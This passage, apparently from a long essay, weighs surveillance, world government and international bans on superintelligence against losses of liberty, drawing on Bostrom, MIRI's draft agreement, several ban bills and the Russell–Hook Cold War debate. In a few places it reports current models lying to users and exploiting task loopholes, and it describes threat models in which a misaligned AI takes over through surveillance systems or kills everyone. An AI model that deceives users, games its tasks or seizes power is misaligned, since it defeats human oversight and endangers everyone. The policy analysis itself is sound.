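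He calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its cost.

AI makes such a price conceivable by replacing most of the labour. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person continuously takes more than four full-time workers, and watching everybody would take over 33 billion workers. Earlier police states had to choose whom to watch. A state with cheap AI could record and analyse everyone, and use people only to check what the AI had flagged. This removes practical barriers to both Bostrom's system and tyranny.

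### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He mentions, among other drawbacks, that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people bland and timid because they know that everything is on record. He adds that a world government could fall to a pernicious ideology and never allow experiments with anything better. He also lists benefits such as less crime, milder punishments and fewer wars.

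However, Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear. A blogger might reveal how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. But he thinks building a well-designed system in calm times might keep frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis.

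Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, write that Bostrom "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". They reject the defence that he was only conducting a thought experiment, because he published in a policy journal, discussed policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk, a podcast and a magazine article. The 2024 book version, which has the same title, repeats the charge.

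In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković defends Bostrom against a similar charge from other critics. He says that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, and that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if we are unlucky enough.

Bostrom argues that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require surveillance of everyone, and he says so in the policy summary at the top of his paper. He doesn't argue that the world should build such a system, so quoting the claim without its condition misrepresents him. But he also writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the downsides, partly because people already know them well. A paper that examines the benefits so much more closely than the downsides can't justify a policy, and an official who cites it in support of the inspectorate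 still has to assess those downsides.

### Would it catch the attackers?

Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack. The system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 attackers and about eight million innocent people, so a flagged person has about a one-in-8,000 chance of being an attacker. Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is this rare.

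Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 8,080 innocent people for every plotter. The rate would have to fall to about 0.0012% to bring that number down to a hundred.

The officers who review each alarm could help a lot. The table assumes they clear 99.9% of innocent people and recognize 99% of attackers. The bottom row uses one attacker per million people, since Bostrom finds it plausible that there are more.

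| System | Innocent people still under suspicion | Attackers caught | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, 1,000 attackers | 8 million | 990 | 10 |
| AI and officers, 1,000 attackers | 8,000 | 980 | 20 |
| AI and officers, 8,000 attackers | 8,000 | 7,841 | 159 |

At ten minutes per alarm, about 167,000 officers could review eight million alarms in one working day, so the system could still work despite its false alarms, but they would make it oppressive. If the AI checked everyone each day with the same error rate, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 31% of innocent people at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same innocent people repeatedly, such as chemists, hobbyists and members of unpopular groups.

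The attackers it misses are a bigger problem, and how much they matter depends on the weapon. If each attacker can destroy one city, a system that misses 20 out of 1,000 saves 980 cities. But if any one of them can kill everyone, the system has to catch all 1,000. With a 99% detection rate, the chance of that is about one in 23,000, even if officers make no further mistakes. To have a 90% chance, the system would need to detect about 99.99% of attackers.

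Mass surveillance is therefore more promising against very large disasters than against extinction, the risk that might seem to justify it. Between these two extremes, it could still reduce the risk considerably. Under the same assumption used above for changing people's motives, cutting the number of successful attackers from 1,000 to 10 would remove about two-thirds of the risk.

All these rates are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones accurately beforehand. There are no past attacks of this kind to train the AI on, and attackers would study the system and look for ways around it.

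### Would it create new dangers?

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the risk that comes from a response to danger. Ćirković suggests that surveillance could produce this risk, proposing that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would destroy civilization. A fictional example is Ye Wenjie, the Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, growing surveillance could create more attackers, who would seem to justify still more surveillance.

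A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković gives no figures. If the system stopped 99% of attackers, their number would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit, but a doubling would be enough if it stopped only half.

A world government's mistakes would also affect everyone. Whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on the kind of failure. If ten governments each had an independent 5% chance of failing badly, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%, compared with 5% for one equally competent world government. The single government is therefore safer when one failure anywhere can kill everyone, as it might with an engineered plague. But some disasters, such as a tyranny that leaves no free country, happen only if every government fails. The chance of that is almost zero with ten governments and still 5% with one. Real governments copy one another's mistakes,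 so the true difference would be smaller in both cases.

The economist Bryan Caplan studied the second kind of failure in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. He argued that totalitarian regimes have weakened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system, and partly because freer and richer countries showed what was possible. Under a world government, he noted, there would be no other countries to show this. Caplan guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one is left.

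Caplan acknowledged that these figures are guesses, but they suggest how large the danger might be. If such a tyranny became permanent and destroyed nearly all of the future's value, a world government that eliminated a 10% risk of extinction would lower the chance of a good future from 90% to 75%. If the tyranny lasted only a thousand years out of millions, the loss would be much smaller. Caplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against world government only for someone who expects the tyranny to be permanent or cares mainly about the coming centuries.

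A world government might also fail to use its power well. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the answer to a destructive arms race becomes "trivial", because the authority can prohibit the weapons. But governments with full control of their territory still subsidize fuels that damage the climate, because the people who benefit are well organized, and a world government would have its own interest groups. Bostrom suggests it could also keep nuclear weapons to deter rebels. Its surveillance would depend on an AI with access to everyone's cameras, and if that AI were misaligned, the system meant to protect people would help it take over.

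### What would it suppress?

A government that has to stay in power for centuries has a reason to distrust any invention that might shift power to someone else, even a harmless one. It could block protective technology as well as weapons. Better vaccines and air filters, for example, might reduce the danger from an engineered plague without surveillance. A world that watched every laboratory might therefore make fewer dangerous discoveries but be less able to cope with those it did make.

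This is a good argument against assuming that surveillance improves safety without any drawbacks, but it doesn't show that faster progress is safer. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Even if researchers discovered a weapon and its antidote on the same day, somebody could use the weapon before factories had made enough of the antidote.

For most of his life, Nielsen implicitly accepted what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly that discoveries are extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He now doubts that open, aggressive research should continue forever, but wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. He is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy, under which, as he sums it up, the world survives but "you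 now live under Big Brother".

Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial" surveillance, which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's and still suppress catastrophic risks. He uses "provably" to mean very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible, not a proof of the whole system. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He is also encouraged that obvious improvements are still untried, since most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, rarely divides the work among groups with different motives, and often faces no effective competition.

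His optimism is more plausible for national surveillance than for a world government. The companies and agencies he mentions operate alongside courts, newspapers, rivals and foreign countries, which may explain much of their restraint. A world government would have no foreign countries to check it, and it could more easily control the courts, newspapers and rivals within its borders.

### Are narrower measures enough?

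Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions. Governments could require background checks in certain biology laboratories, improve protection for whistleblowers, and track dangerous materials. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA.

Narrower measures also produce far fewer false alarms. If a weapon required equipment that only 100,000 people could use, and ten of them were would-be attackers, a check with the same error rates would flag about 100 innocent people and nearly all of the attackers. That is about ten innocent people for each attacker flagged, instead of 8,080, and everyone outside that group would keep their privacy.

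Cooperation on single dangers has also sometimes worked. Cremer and Kemp point to the 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on the subject after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, which successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer. He is less encouraged by the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger but achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

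Ćirković proposes looking for black balls before anyone draws them. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random. A car owner may have no idea which part has failed, but a good mechanic knows how the parts fit together. Researchers could similarly use patent analysis, expert surveys and computer models to map which technologies depend on which others and identify the lines of research that lead to danger. Governments could then steer research away from them. Ćirković means this to add to Bostrom's framework, which already includes slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

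The map could help attackers too. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by revealing dangerous information. In an example from Nielsen, the weapons designer Ted Taylor described a crude nuclear bomb in an interview but left out the details, and a physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. A useful map might have to stay secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to check the restrictions that officials based on it. The map could also miss the kind of surprise that Nielsen's magnesium planet illustrates.

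Narrower measures cover only the dangers people have thought of, and they stop working once a weapon no longer requires rare skills or equipment and anyone can make it at home. These weaknesses are a reason to prepare for particular technologies that are becoming easier to use. Watching everybody because of a danger that nobody has identified would require much stronger evidence.

### Questions to ask of any scheme

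Supporters of a surveillance system or a world government should be able to answer at least these questions:

- Which threat would it stop? The inspectorate's right to enter buildings full of powerful computers is aimed at dangerous AI. Its right to read everyone's messages does much less about a race between companies or states. Supporters should also say whether one successful attack would destroy a city or kill everyone, since that determines how many attackers the system can afford to miss.
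- What are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate? Neither means much without the other, or without the number of people under surveillance. Independent testers could stage mock attacks to estimate both, although real attackers might be better at hiding.
- Who watches the watchers? Bostrom suggests a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only what they need. Somebody has to choose those parties, and they protect nobody if the same government can dismiss them all.
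- How does it end? On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when affordable protection arrives. A law could name that protection in advance, such as a vaccine that can reach everyone within weeks, and require officials to dismantle the system when it exists. If supporters can't name any event that would end the surveillance, they are asking for a permanent loss of liberty, and should weigh it as one, as in the case where a 5% loss outweighs a 1% gain in survival.

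## Judging bans and limits on advanced AI

People who want to ban superintelligence can say exactly what they want to stop, unlike those who want general surveillance against unknown dangers. This danger is also unusual in that training the most capable AI takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could therefore try to control the chips, as they do nuclear material, and leave nearly everyone alone.

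### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has developed this idea in the most detail. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, since transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones.

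In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of the institute's researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explain why the goals would be wrong. Developers don't write an AI's goals. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read the AI's aims from them. An AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone to prevent people from building a rival, or as a side effect of something else. The hardest problems may appear only when AI is so powerful that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake.

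The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI with goals nobody chose would kill everyone. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. This shows that training is unreliable, but not that a superintelligence would leave no survivors. However, Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

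They don't give survival strict priority. They tell world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, and they list the downsides of their own plan, including lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information and some opportunities for authoritarian rule. The delay, which could last decades, would also harm people alive now who might have lived longer with superintelligence.

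### What the draft agreement would require

The United States and China would lead the agreement. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The two countries would form an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. These are the main rules:

- Training. The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, or give an existing model more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
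- Chips. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory onward.
- Research. The technical body supervises or prohibits work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. If it prohibits a line of research, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains free.
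- Researchers. Inspectors may interview people who have worked on restricted topics, follow their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.
- Enforcement. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a member state may respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions. This applies even to countries that never joined.

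The agreement would let people keep using existing AI under supervision, so it is much narrower than a ban on AI. But some of its details are harsher than the list suggests. Anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. That presumption could cover a hospital that trained a diagnostic model above the limits, although a strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

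The Executive Council reviews each use of force afterward. But it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against its own strike. Either could also veto a surprise inspection of its own data centres, which is why the draft relies heavily on each country's spies. The draft would protect the two strongest members from each other much better than it would protect smaller countries from them.

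### Broader calls for a ban

Other campaigns ask for a ban without settling how it would work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". AI Safety Newsletter reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

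An official can't cite those signatures in favor of military strikes or a ban on publishing research, because the text mentions neither. The accompanying explanation lists losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity alongside extinction among the dangers of superintelligence, so some signatories may want a ban to protect liberty. Requiring public support also gives ordinary people a say in ending the prohibition, which the MIRI draft doesn't do, though somebody would have to decide how to measure that support.

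ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI*, it claims the support of over 125 British lawmakers. But the statement they signed, *Campaign Statement*, calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban. Clearer support for a ban came in September 2026, when more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government declined.

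ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences, restrict the precursors of superintelligence, and require the government to seek a global ban. The bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can get around or disable the human authorities. That definition depends on power over people, so a highly capable system that solved only mathematical problems would probably be legal.

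The American bill is much broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition could cover some AI that people already use. The bill would create a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and people who break the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) points out that the bill has little chance of passing a Republican Congress.

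The table compares these measures. Its first four rows come from the MIRI draft.

| Measure | Whose freedom it limits | How far | How long | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | AI companies, universities, governments | Ban on large runs, permits for medium ones | Until the US and China agree to change them | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Chip registration | Owners of clusters worth about $500,000 or more | Constant inspection, possible shutdown | Same | Yes, unless chips have been destroyed |
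| Research limits | AI researchers, teachers, publishers | Ban on some work and some speech | Same | Partly, since skills and careers may be lost |
| Military strikes | Anyone near the target | Possibly death | Until the threat ends | No |
| October 2025 statement | Anyone developing superintelligence | Ban, with no method of enforcement | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Yes |
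| US bill | AI developers | Prison, closure of companies, pause on advanced AI | Permanent ban, pause until new rules exist | Yes, by a later Congress |
| UK bill | AI developers in Britain | Fines or prison, limits on precursors | Until Parliament changes the law | Yes, by a later Parliament |

Supporters of a ban can argue that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a misaligned superintelligence. This argument is strong if people can end the ban. It does not apply to deaths from a military strike to enforce the ban, which cannot be reversed, and it is weaker if the institutions that enforce the ban become too powerful to remove.

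### Watching chips or watching people

For the largest training runs, watching a few data centres is clearly far less intrusive than watching people. A site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities without monitoring people's private communications. But the draft sets its limit at 16 chips, and sites with fewer than 100 are quite difficult to find.

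But the research limits require watching people from the start, and how many depends on how widely inspectors search. The table uses the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the worldwide surveillance example.

| Group under observation | Approximate size | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 5 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 70 |
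| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million | 1,000 |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million or more | 10,000 or more |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8 million |

Even the widest of these searches is far smaller than surveillance of everyone, but the people affected would still lose considerable freedom. They couldn't publish certain ideas or teach them to students, even if they had no plans to build anything. The nearest American precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

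MIRI's researchers include these limits because inspectors who watched only chips would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to keep the same margin of safety. The computing needed to train an AI of a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after n years a cluster of 16/rⁿ chips can do what 16 can do today. The next table shows when that cluster shrinks to a single home computer.

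| Computing needed each year falls by a factor of | Years until a home computer can do the work of 16 H100s today |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2–2.8 |
| 3 | 3.5–4.6 |
| 1.5 | 9.5–12.5 |
| 1.1 | 41–53 |

This calculation leaves out improvements in home computers, which would shorten the times. But a home computer that powerful wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since it would take years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, and the limit itself is cautious. Governments could let the safety margin shrink for a while, but not for decades at the present rate. To keep the margin for 20 years without monitoring homes, they would have to hold efficiency gains below about 20–30% a year.

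Chip controls would therefore have to extend to home computers if the research limits failed. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They would restrict the speech of thousands of researchers to protect everyone else's privacy. That trade-off is reasonable only if the restricted research stays secret, and a single idea can matter a great deal. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of progress.

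The draft, which dates from November 2025, also assumes that existing AI can't contribute much to building superintelligence. If it can, inspectors would also have to check what people use AI for, which its drafters say would take more invasive measures. On November 30, 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AI development may soon need little or no human involvement. Inspectors might then have to look at ordinary users' requests as well as the machines that process them, so the comparison with nuclear inspections gets weaker each year that governments wait.

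### How a halt could become permanent

The drafters want the halt to end once alignment research has a long record of success and people have dealt with problems such as misuse and concentrated power. But these conditions aren't binding. The agreement has no end date, and either the United States or China can veto higher limits. Other countries can ask for changes at a review conference every three years, but they can't make changes themselves.

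A country may leave after giving 12 months' notice. Before it goes, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it remains a possible target of military action. These conditions make sense if one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, but they also mean the right to leave offers little protection against a halt that has gone on too long.

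A permanent halt might prevent humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, which would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Suppose the agreement lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, but has a probability s of never ending, in which case 90% of the future's value is lost. It is worth signing if

0.95 × (1 − 0.9s) > 0.90

This is true if s is below about 6%. If the agreement instead lowered the risk from 50% to 25%, s could be as high as 37%. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism can therefore accept a halt with a weak exit, whereas someone who thinks the risk is 10% should insist on a better one. For example, the research limits could expire every five years unless both countries renewed them, while chip registration continued. This would make the agreement less secure, because either country could end the research limits by refusing to renew them.

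### Would it lead to a world state?

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks people worry too much about catastrophe and too little about the government they might accept to prevent it. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he warned that fear of nuclear war, climate change and AI leads toward a single world state. He described this state as the rule of the Antichrist, and gave the example of a government that controls all computers and records every keystroke to stop dangerous AI.

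The history of nuclear weapons is some evidence against his view. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, and it has not led to a world state. The MIRI draft also leaves countries their own armies, laws and police, and limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in any country.

Thiel's warning is stronger when applied to enforcement. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world survived. But MIRI's researchers believe nobody can be allowed to build even one misaligned superintelligence. Inspectors who must prevent every failure will always have a reason to ask for more power, and each request will look small compared with extinction. Strict priority for preventing extinction could therefore return in practice, even though the drafters don't defend it.

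They reply that the present course carries far more authoritarian risk. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people might control it. This concern is serious, but it is in tension with their main argument, because nobody can rule through a superintelligence they can't control. The danger therefore exists mainly if alignment succeeds, which they consider unlikely. The reply should be more persuasive to people who worry less about alignment than they do. A halt would also leave governments free to use existing AI for surveillance and propaganda.

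### Defence and resilience as alternatives

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes extinction from AI seriously but also fears concentrated power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up the development and wide adoption of technologies that favor defence, such as secure software, air filters and better vaccines. Anyone could use them without permission, and they would help against both criminals and tyrants. He also ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade or let one group monopolize it. Most chose delay in every poll, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His respondents probably share many of his views, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion.

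Scher and colleagues object that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where effective defences are possible, attackers may strike before they are ready. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but defensive measures would also make a halt safer and are worth having in any case.

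Buterin later accepted a limited halt as a last resort. His *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggests requiring industrial AI chips to get new signatures every week from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so no government could shut down a rival's machines and keep its own running. At the present rate of progress, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four, which fits the short emergency he envisions. The plan needs no bans on research and no inspectors to read users' requests, so it restricts liberty much less than MIRI's. But it would gain only a little time and could shut down useful services that depend on those chips.

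In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence is a useful basis for policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restricting who may develop AI. They argue that restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper, and that they leave everyone dependent on models from a few companies or agencies, so one theft or hidden flaw would affect them all. They would rather strengthen many separate defences, for instance by making it harder to produce a virus from a digital design.

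This is probably the best approach to dangers people could recover from. It can't help after extinction, so the dispute is about whether AI could become powerful enough to defeat every defence at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI's power depends on what people let it do as well as on its intelligence, and that people can limit its access. Progress since 2025 has made their view harder to rely on. Burnham's office says the best models are improving much faster than anyone expected. But AI can become capable quickly while companies and governments adopt it slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about society could prove more accurate than their forecast about the technology.

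### AI as a threat to democracy

The objections so far treat limits on AI as a loss of liberty. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, argues that a lack of limits also threatens liberty. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) fears "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them to. People who lose control to such an AI can't remove it by voting. He proposes an international network of laboratories to develop safe and defensive AI, so he has something in common with both Buterin and MIRI.

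Bengio's argument can change how much harm from an agreement is worth accepting. Suppose an agreement lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If extinction is the only danger, the agreement breaks even when its own harm reduces the future's value by 5.3%. Now suppose that, if humanity survives without the agreement, there is also a 10% chance that AI or a few people who control it take permanent power and halve the future's value. Suppose the agreement cuts this chance to 5%. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 without the agreement and 0.95 × 0.975 = 0.926 with it, before subtracting the agreement's own harm. The break-even loss rises to 7.7%.

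The extra 2.4 points come from counting the risks to liberty both with a ban and without one, not from giving survival more weight. Opponents of a ban often count only the tyranny that enforcement might bring, and supporters make the opposite mistake if they count only the tyranny that AI might bring.

### What powerful actors put first

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring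 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, though he offered to collaborate.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that models would have to accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it hadn't yet used it in training. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

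Burnham wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would also cover independent checks and disclosure of risks. The compact would fall well short of Sobel's ban. Figueiredo (2026) reported in September, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government was considering only narrower measures against risks to national security.

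Donald Trump has put neither control nor survival first. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On December 3 the White House announced voluntary commitments from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

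A rule that puts control first can conflict with one that puts survival first. In the earlier example, AI has a 10% chance of taking control and a 2% chance of causing extinction. Making AI perfectly obedient would eliminate the takeovers, but might give attackers a 3% chance of killing everyone with its help. In that case, the chance of losing control would fall from 10% to 3%, even if extinction counts as losing it, but the chance of extinction would rise from 2% to 3%. Someone who puts control first would therefore make AI obedient, while someone who puts survival first would refuse.

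"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. The phrase would cover control by a dictator with an obedient superintelligence or by a company that answered to nobody. Burnham says more specifically that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future.

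## Deciding when survival would not be worth its price

A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could keep humans alive and in control, but many people would still reject survival on those terms. In a similar Cold War dispute, the American philosopher Sidney Hook and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958 about whether the West should risk nuclear war to avoid Communist rule. The Russell Archives list their July articles as Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Both men restated their positions within four years.

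### Red or dead

In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) answers people who quoted the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's line "Give me Liberty, or give me Death". Russell argues that Henry's death might have helped others become free, but people who died in a nuclear war wouldn't be dying for liberty. The war might end the species or leave scattered bands of looters, and at best it would leave harsh governments that rationed everything.

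Russell argues that even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could improve it, as people had eventually reformed or overthrown past tyrannies. Extinction would rule that out. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible," he writes, and he applies the same argument to Communists who would rather see humanity die than capitalism win.

Russell also thought that nuclear deterrence was more dangerous than it looked. American radar had mistaken flocks of birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers had set off before anyone noticed the error. Such a mistake is unlikely to start a war in any given month, but the risk adds up. Russell gives no figure, but a 1% chance each year would come to about 39% over 50 years.

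In the symposium *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) replied to this way of thinking by calling the choice between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd", because the balance of terror could last until both sides agreed to disarm under controls. He thought that Soviet leaders would start a war only if they expected an easy victory, and that a West that disarmed alone might end up "both Red and Dead".

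Hook also denies that a nuclear war would have to kill everyone, and an estimate in Russell's book supports him. In 1958 the US Secretary of Defense expected such a war to kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everybody in Western Europe and Britain. Most of the world's population would have survived. But Russell expected scientists to invent worse weapons, and in this respect the risk from AI is closer to his fears than to the 1958 estimate.

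Hook's moral argument is that if fear of a terrible death justifies surrender, the people who died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone expected them to die fighting evils that others find tolerable. This is a good answer to someone who wants survival on any terms, but a weaker one to Russell, because soldiers who fought Hitler risked their own lives and not the existence of later generations.

Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* mocked the idea that the West could survive first and then "reopen its museum of values", pointing out that the Russians also promised freedom as soon as they had defeated capitalism. Supporters of the inspectorate would need a better guarantee than a promise of freedom later.

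The German philosopher Karl Jaspers refused to accept either nuclear war or totalitarian rule. Time's *Books* (1961), a review of his *The Future of Mankind*, describes his view that nuclear war threatens life itself and totalitarian rule threatens "a life that is worth living". He thought the worst outcome was not certain in either case, since one bomb might not lead to the use of all the others, and an enslaved humanity might eventually recover its freedom. Jaspers was right to reject false certainty, but someone choosing between two risks still needs to compare them. No real policy offers a plain choice between Soviet rule and nuclear war, as McMahan (1986) notes, so people were choosing between different chances of each.

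### If a tyranny could last forever

Russell's comparison depends on tyrannies ending. Hook had already given reasons why a worldwide Communist dictatorship might not. Resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting him. A Communist dictatorship would also set up its own underground to catch the real one, and with a monopoly of nuclear weapons it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels.

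Jaspers had a similar fear in 1945. Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* quotes a passage in which he imagines the English-speaking countries falling to a dictatorship from within, leaving no "outside" to liberate anyone. He still believed that nobody could enslave humanity forever, but called this a very distant comfort.

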